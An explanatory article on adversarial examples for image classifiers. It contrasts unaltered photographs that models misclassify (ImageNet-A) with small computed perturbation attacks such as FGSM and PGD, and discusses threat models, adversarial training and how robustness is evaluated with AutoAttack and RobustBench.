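# Natural adversarial examples and norm-bounded perturbation attacks as threat models

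## Classifiers, adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "dragonfly" or "stop sign". Classifiers that make few mistakes on standard tests can still fail badly on certain pictures that people find or construct. Researchers call many of these pictures adversarial examples, but they disagree about how broadly the term should apply.

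In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ordinary, unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. One classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly as a skunk. They suspect that such models rely too heavily on colour and texture, which may explain this error, since the dragonfly is black and white.

In the other case, a neural network called GoogLeNet correctly classified a picture of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then computed a tiny amount to add to or subtract from each colour value in the picture. The network labelled the result a gibbon, although a person sees the same panda in both pictures. The amount was .007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. According to Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*,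 it was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture in the published paper.

### What a classifier computes

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of its red, green and blue. In an 8-bit file, each number runs from 0 to 255. Even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. The classifier takes all of them as input and outputs a score for each category, and the category with the highest score is its answer.

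Batra, in a university lecture on the simplest kind of classifier, works through a picture of only four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three categories. Each category has its own four weights and a constant. For "cat" the weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the score is

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The same kind of sum gives "dog" a score of 437.9, and "ship" scores in between, so the classifier outputs "dog". Networks such as GoogLeNet stack many layers of these sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and turn the final scores into probabilities. A computer sets the weights during training. It runs through many labelled pictures, measures the classifier's mistakes as a single number called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

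A gradient lists how fast one quantity changes as each of several others changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the cost with respect to the weights to decide which way to adjust them. An attacker can leave the weights alone and take the gradient with respect to the pixels. In the four-pixel example, the gradient of the cat score is the four cat weights. Raising the fourth pixel by one step increases the score by 2, and lowering the second by one step increases it by 0.5. Moving all four pixels one step in whichever direction raises the score increases it by 2.8. A real photograph has thousands of values to change, and Goodfellow and colleagues explain the gibbon example as the result of many negligible changes that add up to a large one. In OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), the attacker takes a photograph of an airplane, works out which direction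 makes "cat" more probable, and shifts the pixels slightly that way.

### ImageNet and test error

The dragonfly and the panda are both categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its creators introduced it in 2009 with over 3 million images, when the usual collections held tens of thousands (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition based on it, which began in 2010. "Trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on the competition's 2012 edition, ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories, over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The categories are lopsided. They include 118 breeds of dog but only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), according to the textbook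 *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

Test error is the share of pictures kept out of training for which the classifier's top answer differs from the label, and accuracy is the remaining share. Most researchers compute ImageNet accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, and accuracy is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Test error estimates how often a classifier will go wrong on new pictures, provided that they come from the same source as the training pictures and are drawn independently of one another. Statisticians abbreviate these assumptions to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

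The labels are a further weakness. Volkov and colleagues had annotators recheck the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images showed objects from several categories. The original label often reflects the search query that turned up the picture. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the mistakes of ResNet-50, a widely used network. It gets about a quarter of the validation images wrong, and 28% of those have a wrong label, so about 7% of all validation images count against the model because of a bad label. Anyone who searches real photographs for a classifier's failures will collect some of these mislabeled images by accident. The panda attack avoids this problem because it starts from a picture whose label matches the classifier's prediction.

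### The discovery of 2013

Goodfellow (2018) recalls in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that before about 2013, classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary test images that few researchers were interested in adversarial examples. Unusual mistakes became worth explaining once scores on several benchmarks approached human level.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated a classifier as a map from pixel values to labels. They searched near correctly classified pictures for points with a different label, and reliably found them. In one demonstration, they slightly changed pictures that the network AlexNet had classified correctly, and it labeled all of them "ostrich". On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% of the digits right after they added heavy random noise, but none after they made tiny computed changes.

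The comparison with random noise is central to the discovery of adversarial examples because it shows that classifiers are not merely sensitive to any corruption of the image. A computed perturbation changes every pixel's value in the direction that harms the classification, whereas random noise changes some pixels in that direction and others in the opposite one, so its effects largely cancel.

Earlier in 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues had published a gradient-based attack similar to the one from Szegedy's group, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) credits both groups with independent discovery. Researchers had already demonstrated attacks on spam filters, which used simpler classifiers, by 2004.

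### Definitions, broad and narrow

Ian Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper, where it meant a slightly altered picture. He later preferred a broader definition, which he and his co-authors published through OpenAI in 2017: adversarial examples are inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Under this definition, the input doesn't have to be a slightly altered picture, or an altered picture at all. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use the criterion that an adversary supplied the input.

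Goodfellow's illustration is a photograph he took with his phone of an apple in a mesh bag. A state-of-the-art vision model tagged it only as "material". His family were not certain what it was, but they could tell it was fruit, and their best guess was an apple. He counts the picture as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. He defines the correct answer by what the object actually is, and treats human judgement as the best available proxy for that. He also does not require an adversarial example to fool the model. If success were required, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and nobody could measure progress.

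Narrower definitions remain in use. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) requires an input that someone has "modified very slightly", and the 2025 NIST glossary still requires "a modified testing sample". The dragonfly photograph meets neither definition because nobody modified it. Under the 2017 definition, it is an adversarial example if someone chose it to fool a classifier, but an ordinary error if a hiker uploaded it to identify the insect.

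One could object that selecting an image is not the same as designing it. Goodfellow's apple photo does not quite settle this, because he arranged or at least composed the shot himself. Hendrycks and colleagues read the 2017 definition broadly, quoting it and adding that real-world images, too, "may be chosen adversarially". They use "natural adversarial example" to mean a real, unmodified image, clear to people, that someone has selected because a given model gets it wrong.

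### The parts of a threat model

The same image file can be an attack in one case and an accident in another, so describing the image is not enough to assess a system's security. Security researchers therefore define a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions, and judge the system against it.

An attacker may want to cause any error (an untargeted attack) or a specific error (a targeted attack). Goodfellow's example is a door that opens by face recognition. An intruder needs the system to identify him as someone with access, so being misidentified as someone without access doesn't help him.

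Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model's internals and can compute gradients directly, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the panda. In the black-box setting, the attacker has access to the model's outputs at most. Some attackers fall between the two, such as one who knows the network's design but not its weights, and Goodfellow complains that authors use "black-box" for several levels of access without specifying which. White-box attackers are rarer in practice, but NIST studies them because they test a system against the worst case.

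An attacker's action space is the set of inputs they are allowed or able to submit. In the panda example, it contains the original picture and everything within a tiny distance of it. In the dragonfly example, it contains any real photograph the attacker can obtain. The two sets are very different, and neither contains the other.

It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can collect the attacks and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues explain that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model only produces one more kind of data, which the defender can sample. Text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words with which websites try to keep out automated visitors, are an example. The website's designer is the attacker and has to publish the puzzles before anyone builds a program to read them. Such programs have beaten text CAPTCHAs since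 2013. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished model and tailor inputs to it. Goodfellow considers this order of play the main reason why the problem remained unsolved.

### Average and worst case, accident and attack

Let f(x) be the class that the classifier assigns to image x, and let y be the correct class. Test error is an average-case error, the probability that f(x) ≠ y when x is drawn at random from the usual source of images. The worst-case error also depends on A(x), the set of inputs that an attacker may submit in place of x. It is the probability, over the same random draw of x, that A(x) contains at least one input that the classifier gets wrong. The two errors are equal when A(x) contains only x. Adding inputs to A(x) can raise the worst-case error but cannot lower it.

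In the least restrictive threat model, the attacker may submit any input, so a single mistake is enough for an attack to succeed. A classifier with 1% error on 50,000 pictures gets 500 of them wrong, and an attacker who finds one of the 500 can submit it repeatedly, which breaks the assumption that inputs arrive independently. Perturbation research assumes a much more restricted attacker. Gilmer and colleagues point out that its usual measure takes the worst change to each picture and then averages over randomly drawn pictures, so it gives no guarantee about any particular input.

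Whether to choose a model by its error on clean inputs or on adversarial ones depends on how often attacks occur. Goodfellow compared an undefended ImageNet classifier with one whose defense against perturbations caused more mistakes on clean images. The defended model was the better choice only if at least about 7% of its inputs were adversarial. This figure is uncertain because a stronger attack could lower the accuracy assumed in the comparison.

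Failures can also be classified by cause. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) separates intentional failures, which an active adversary causes, from unintentional ones. It lists perturbation attacks as intentional and natural adversarial examples as unintentional. NIST covers only intentional failures. The division is useful for organising security work, but it fits perturbation attacks better than natural adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues mention stop signs that blow over in the wind. A vandal can also knock one over, and an approaching car would face the same scene. Similarly, real photographs that a classifier gets wrong occur without an adversary, but an attacker can also search for them. Goodfellow and colleagues built the panda's perturbation from a kind of input that is unlikely to occur naturally, so it will hardly ever appear unless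 someone computes it.

Anyone deciding whether a classifier is fit for use therefore needs to know whether a model that still recognised the panda after the attack would also recognise the dragonfly. If it would not, they need to know which picture is the better guide to the mistakes the model will make once people rely on it.

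## Norm-bounded perturbation attacks: definition and method

The panda attack allows only tiny changes to a picture. To define "tiny" so that a program can check it, researchers list the change to every colour value and reduce the list to one number, its norm. They accept an attack only if the norm stays within a set budget, ε.

### Measuring a perturbation

Suppose a grey picture has three pixels with the values 120, 200 and 64, and an attacker changes them to 123, 196 and 64. The perturbation δ is (3, −4, 0). Its ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the size of the largest single change, which is 4. Its ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5. Its ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed, which is 2, although ℓ0 is not strictly a norm. Most papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 4 becomes 4/255.

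An ℓ0 budget allows a few drastic changes, such as turning two pixels white, while a max-norm budget allows a small change to every pixel at once. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change or spread it out. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, the usual budgets are 8/255 in the max norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. With the ℓ2 budget, an attacker can move one colour value by 127 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps each. With the max-norm budget, the attacker can move all 3,072 by 8 steps each. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) therefore treats the ℓ2 budget as the weaker threat.

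The images within the budget form a norm ball around the original image. Under the max norm, this ball is shaped like a box, because each pixel value can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others.

### From one step to many

Let x be the starting point, y its correct class and L the loss. The attacker's problem is to

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε,

where p says which norm applies, and every colour value must stay within its legal range. What the attacker is really after is a wrong answer, but "right or wrong" jumps from one to the other without a slope to follow. The loss rises smoothly. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%.

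*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this fixed-budget attack from one that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The second attack is more informative, because running it once on each picture shows how accuracy falls as the budget grows. Both attacks pose problems that are usually too hard to solve exactly, so attackers use approximations.

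The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with which Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda example. The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value, and keeps only the signs:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

If the gradient for the three-pixel picture is (0.02, −0.5, 0.001) and the budget is 4 steps, the pixels move by +4, −4 and +4. The third pixel has little effect, but it still moves the full distance because under the max norm, changing one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. On the MNIST digits, applying this method once with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale made a simple linear classifier wrong 99.9% of the time and a neural network wrong 89.4% of the time.

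FGSM is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture moves, so a direction that was right at the start can be wrong a few steps later. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. The update is

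xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any picture that has left the norm ball back to the nearest point inside it. For the max norm, projecting just means clipping each value.

If a pixel has the value 100 and the budget is 8, the attacker can change it to any value from 92 to 108. The attacker starts from a random point in the ball, where this pixel might be 105. With a step size of 2, a positive gradient moves the pixel to 107. A second positive gradient moves it to 109, which the projection clips to 108. The other pixels have also moved, so the gradient for this one may now be negative, which would move it back to 106. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker checks the classifier's prediction and can start again from another random point.

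PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss in the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and proposed PGD as a stand-in for all such attacks.

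### Why tiny changes are enough

A linear model shows where the attack gets its force. Many ImageNet classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, which makes 150,528 inputs. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of these inputs and every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative. No single input matters much: moving one by 4/255 shifts the score by about 0.000016. An attacker who moves every input by 4/255 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by

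150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36.

If the score is the difference between two categories' scores, a shift of 2.36 multiplies the odds between them by more than 10.

Now let the signs be random. Each input still moves by 4/255, so the max norm is the same, but the changes now largely cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006.

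The computed perturbation is √n times as strong as the random one, about 388 times here, so its advantage grows with the number of inputs. With the same weights and budget but only the 784 inputs of an MNIST digit, the computed shift would be 0.012 and the ratio would be 28.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general form of the shift as εmn for n weights of average size m, so it grows with n while the max norm stays at ε. They argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave nearly linearly because their designers choose components that are easy to train. The success of FGSM supports this, since one step along a straight line would often fail if the loss curved sharply. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on randomly perturbed digits, but this hardly helped. These networks got 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM pictures wrong, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for the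 network trained without noise.

### Why researchers settled on the norm ball

When an attack produces new pictures, someone normally has to label them. Keeping each perturbed picture within a small enough norm ball around the original avoids this, because a slightly perturbed panda is still a panda and keeps the original's label. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. A program can therefore generate, label and score millions of attacks without anyone looking at them.

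The rule fails if the budget is too large. With ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could recover the labels. Even a small norm is only a rough guide to what people notice. Mądry and colleagues chose the ball to capture which pictures look alike, but they regarded it as a starting point and called for fuller measures of similarity.

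The ball is also mathematically convenient, because the projection in PGD has a simple formula for the max norm and the ℓ2 norm. Once researchers agree on a norm and a budget, they can measure a model's resistance with one number, its robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures it still classifies correctly after the attack. Dong and colleagues calculate the attack success rate differently, counting only pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model has 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy, it misclassifies 40% of the attacked pictures, but the attack success rate is only a third, because the attack succeeded on 30 of every 90 pictures that the model originally got right.

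### Adversarial training

The same formula yields a defence. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ the expected value of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε ].

Each training step runs an attack on every picture in a small batch, using the current weights, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed pictures. The attacks have to be fresh each time because perturbations that worked against earlier weights may not work against the current ones.

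Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by using FGSM for the inner attack and training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed digits. The network's error on FGSM pictures fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead, and reached 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. They found that a network must be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify clean pictures.

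Training with PGD requires much more computation than ordinary training. An ordinary update to the weights takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and each PGD step adds another of both, so training with ten steps takes about eleven times as much computation. The robust ImageNet models that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used only three steps to reduce the computation, but each update still took about four times as much as an ordinary one. Three of the four models were trained for 300 passes through the data.

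Making a model robust can also lower its accuracy on clean pictures. This did not happen on MNIST, where the clean error of Goodfellow's network fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. It does happen on harder pictures. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures under the max norm, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons rest on an approximate match, but all the ImageNet ones are exact. Many of the ordinary ImageNet scores came from models trained with an older recipe, so the gap to a well-trained ordinary model today is probably larger. Some theorists consider the loss inherent, while others expect better training to remove it. It has shrunk over the years but has not disappeared.

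### Why reported robustness is an upper bound

A perturbation that fools the model shows that the model is vulnerable on that image, but an attack can miss such a perturbation even when one exists. Evaluators count an image as robust whenever the attack fails, so the robust accuracy they report can be too high but not too low. One of Reznik and colleagues' models, a ResNet-101, had 46.5% robust accuracy against PGD with 100 steps, but 42.2% against a stronger set of attacks on the same 1,000 images.

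Computing a network's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, according to Gilmer and colleagues, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. For some networks, there is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change their answer on certain pictures. One small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, has provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and measured robust accuracy of 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. Its accuracy on unperturbed pictures is only 44.73%.

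Most defences have no such lower bound, and later attacks broke many of them. Defensive distillation, an early proposal, seemed to improve robustness until a stronger attack defeated it. By mid-2018 Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that had turned out less robust than reported. These findings all came from three papers by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, one of them written with Anish Athalye. Some defences had made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the perturbations that would fool the model.

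Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* how this can happen by accident. A network with very large scores gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the evaluator counts the image as robust. In one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero for almost every colour value. When Croce and Hein divided the model's scores by a constant, which does not change its answers, PGD began to work.

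Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign for such failures, which they call hardness inversion, where a defence appears to do better against a more powerful attacker. A white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, can always ignore the extra information and attack as a black-box attacker would. If a paper reports higher accuracy under white-box attacks than under black-box ones, the white-box attack's search probably got stuck.

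### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with steps of twice the budget and check progress at set intervals. If the loss has stopped improving, they halve the step and return to the best point so far. One of the two replaces cross-entropy with a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled, which removes the rounding problem. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

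Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it finds the worst case.

RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard. Its maintainers reported that there were already more than 3,000 papers on the subject and that it was still unclear which approaches worked. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model on its leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Several published defences are also at or near zero, while Mądry and colleagues' model has 44.04% robust accuracy. In April 2026 the leader was a 2024 model with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, whose developers had added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. This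 is a large improvement, but an attacker with full access can still make the best model fail on more than a quarter of the images. Progress has also stalled on the leaderboard, where Bunzel found no model newer than 2024.

AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to a trained robust model to suppress small variations in its internal signals. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to improve three leading models. The leaderboard also lists results from an attack tailored to MeanSparse, which uses an approximate gradient in place of the one the added operation distorts. Under that attack, all three modified models scored lower than the models they were built from. The CIFAR-100 row below, for a version of the task with 100 categories, comes from a separate RobustBench ranking.

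| Original model | Robust accuracy of the original | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

This matters for ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255. Among the 30 leaderboard models in Bunzel's comparison, another MeanSparse model has the highest AutoAttack score, 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. Bunzel reports only AutoAttack results, and a tailored attack might well lower this score too. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% robust accuracy and 79.7% clean accuracy for Swin-L, a model without MeanSparse. They used only 1,000 images, so the margin of error is about three points either way and the two models are effectively tied. Outside this group, *Revisiting Adversarial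 Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% for a model with a billion parameters.

Small differences between papers' results mean little for the same reason. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, skips one of the four attacks and tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images, and its figures are about half a point above the leaderboard's.

Rankings also depend on the perturbation budget, since a model that holds up better than another at 4/255 may do worse at 8/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore measured accuracy over a range of budgets. When they moved away from the leaderboard's budget, all ten of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two places under the max norm, and 17 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five under the ℓ2 norm. They also assembled sets of smallest-perturbation attacks that did at least as well as AutoAttack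 on most of the 13 defences they held back for testing.

The choice of norm also matters. Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training gave some protection against attacks under norms not used in training. Scionis and colleagues caution that a model that withstands small changes across the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels, which the public leaderboards do not test.

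## Natural adversarial examples: definition and search

Instead of changing a photograph, someone looking for natural adversarial examples goes through many unaltered ones to find those the model gets wrong.

### The conditions

A natural adversarial example has to be real, unmodified, clear to people and selected because a stated model gets it wrong. If nobody selected it, it is an ordinary test error. If people can't tell what it shows either, they learn little about the model from its error. The model has to be stated because another model may classify the same picture correctly. DeiT-base, a later network, correctly classifies 28.2% of ImageNet-A, the collection that Hendrycks and colleagues built from the mistakes of ResNet-50, so the pictures in that 28.2% are not adversarial examples for DeiT-base.

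Collins, French and colleagues (2025) use a looser definition in *NatADiff*. They count every natural image on which the classifier disagrees with a perfect human judge, and equate natural adversarial examples with test-time errors. They also treat them as a special case of norm-bounded examples, since every photograph is at distance zero from itself. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, rule this out by requiring the classifier to label the starting image correctly. A misclassified photograph then counts as a perturbation-based example only if a correctly classified test image lies within the perturbation budget. This requirement makes their definition more useful for comparing the two threat models, because the one in *NatADiff* counts unmodified photographs as perturbation attacks.

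### Choosing from a pool or searching a ball

Suppose someone has a pool of N labelled photographs, x₁ to x_N, with correct classes y₁ to y_N. They run the classifier f on each and keep

{ xᵢ : f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ }.

A searcher who tests N photographs from a source on which the model's error rate is p can expect to find about Np failures. If the photographs are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 1%, 50 photographs give an expected 0.5 failures and about a 40% chance of finding any, while 5,000 photographs give an expected 50. To find more failures, the searcher needs more photographs or a source with a higher error rate.

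The perturbation attacker maximises the loss over the norm ball around one photograph. With 8-bit colours this set is also finite, but it is too large to search exhaustively. A max-norm budget of 8 steps allows up to 17 settings for each of the 150,528 colour values in a typical ImageNet input, so the number of possible pictures has about 185,000 digits. The attacker therefore needs a way to guide the search, usually the gradient. Searching a pool of photographs takes one run of the model per photograph and requires only the model's predictions.

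However, searching a pool can find only the errors it already contains. PGD can start from whichever photograph the attacker has to use and aim for a particular wrong label. For an attacker searching for a dragonfly that the model labels "skunk", the relevant p is the frequency of that single confusion, which may be tiny.

### How Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs from 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Hendrycks and colleagues chose categories for which a mistake would be egregious, because confusing a Persian cat with a candle is stronger evidence of a flawed classifier than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They left out categories that were rare, such as "snow leopard", had changed since 2012, such as "iPod", were common backdrops, such as "valley", or overlapped, such as "bee" and "honeycomb".

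They needed a large pool of candidates because, with only the original ImageNet test images, some categories would have had no pictures left after the first filter. They downloaded pictures from sites including iNaturalist, where users post and label pictures of wildlife, the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the search engine DuckDuckGo. The 2019 preprint lists only iNaturalist and Flickr, and explains that they relied on users' labels because search engines rank images with their own neural networks, which could hide the pictures that such networks fail on. The 2021 paper adds DuckDuckGo and drops this explanation. Any bias from DuckDuckGo's ranking would make the pool less complete, but would not let easy pictures into the final set, since every candidate still had to pass the filter.

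Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks of similar accuracy. They had fine-tuned one on the 200 categories. The other was an ordinary 1,000-category model, from which they used only the 200 relevant scores. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. The paper follows the dragonfly category through all the stages.

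| Stage | Dragonfly images left | Share kept | What the stage selects for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | | Photographs that users labelled as dragonflies |
| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% | Clear errors that persist across crops and networks |
| At most 15 images per confusion | 1,452 | 16.3% | Many different wrong answers |
| Human review | 80 | 5.5% | One recognisable dragonfly, and no other category |

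The crop rule removes pictures that the networks misclassify only because of unlucky framing. If each of the 20 answers had an independent 25% chance of being wrong, fewer than one photograph in a trillion would survive. 11% survived, so the errors on different crops of a photograph must be strongly correlated. This share is surprisingly high, because ordinary classifiers get at most about 10% of the usual ImageNet pictures in these 200 categories wrong, and this filter requires more than one wrong answer. Either the iNaturalist dragonflies are harder than ImageNet's, or many of the pictures are mislabelled or barely show the insect.

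The 15% rule removes near misses, such as a picture of a dragonfly for which "dragonfly" was a close second. It doesn't limit the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer. For example, the classifier labels one dragonfly image in ImageNet-A "manhole cover" with 99% confidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues added the limit on confusions because a few mistakes, such as Persian cat for lynx, were greatly over-represented. Since 1,452 dragonfly images remained with at most 15 per wrong answer, the networks must have mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 other categories. Because of the limit, the frequencies of mistakes in ImageNet-A do not match those in the pool. A mistake that occurred 2,000 times can have the same weight on the shortlist as one that occurred 15 times. Accuracy on ImageNet-A is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model will misclassify photographs from iNaturalist or elsewhere.

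Human review is essential because a filter that keeps the networks' errors also concentrates bad labels. If 1% of the 81,413 labels were wrong, the networks' predictions would rightly differ from most of those 814 labels, so mislabelled photographs could make up as much as 9% of the 8,925 that passed the filter. Graduate students reviewed the photographs over several months and memorised the categories so that they would notice when a picture showed more than one. Basart (2021), one of ImageNet-A's creators, explains in the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that "high-quality" meant a single, recognisable instance of the category. The reviewers selected a low share of the photographs partly because their time was limited, and they could have chosen hundreds more dragonflies. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of the final set correctly.

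About one in a thousand downloaded dragonfly images ended up in the test set. The selected images differ as a group from ordinary ImageNet images. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this difference with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the statistics of the features that a reference network extracts from them. The FID is 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test images and 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation images.

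The 2021 paper also describes a companion set, ImageNet-O, with 2,000 pictures of things that belong to none of the 1,000 categories. A ResNet-50 assigned each picture to a category with high confidence. The error is the high confidence, since no category was correct. The definition therefore covers these pictures only if "gets it wrong" includes being confident when no category fits.

### Is "adversarial" the right word?

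The dragonfly photograph is adversarial, if at all, because of how it was selected for the test set, since nobody designed it to fool a classifier. In the 2019 preprint, Hendrycks and colleagues compare their procedure with that of Song, Shu and colleagues, who generate synthetic images and discard those that fail to fool a classifier. ImageNet-A applies the same kind of filter to real images. The word "adversarial" fits better when an attacker submits such a picture on purpose, a threat that the preprint also mentions.

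The objection is that "adversarial" then applies to any error somebody has noticed. Every classifier makes mistakes, and collecting them is a normal part of testing. The creators seem to have moved some way towards this view. The 2019 preprint uses "natural adversarial examples" throughout, while the 2021 paper keeps the phrase as its title but mostly calls the images "adversarially filtered".

The later wording is more accurate for a test set because it describes how the images were selected, which stays true even when a newer model classifies one of them correctly. It also fits an existing technique, adversarial filtering, which Hendrycks and colleagues credit to a 1995 work by Kah Kay Sung and which builders of language datasets had recently adopted. Those builders remove only the easiest examples, whereas ImageNet-A also drops those of medium difficulty and keeps only the hardest. "Natural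 adversarial example" remains the better term for a single picture that someone submits to a particular model because the model will misclassify it.

### Borderline cases

"Unmodified" here can only mean that nobody altered the picture to change the model's prediction, because cameras process and compress every picture and classifiers usually receive a resized version. Some photographs in ImageNet-A also have a decorative frame over them, presumably added by whoever posted them.

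Hendrycks and colleagues show frames from a video of a swimming alligator in which the predicted category changes erratically. Classifiers label other pictures of the animal "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". A frame selected because it causes such an error is a natural adversarial example, provided that the alligator is clear in that frame. Someone watching the whole video might recognise the alligator in a blurred frame from the frames around it, but the model receives only a single frame, so a fair comparison shows people only that frame too.

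Neighbouring frames are rarely within a max-norm budget of each other, even when they resemble a perturbation attack because they look almost the same but the model classifies them differently. When a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, a colour value changes by 255 steps, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8 steps.

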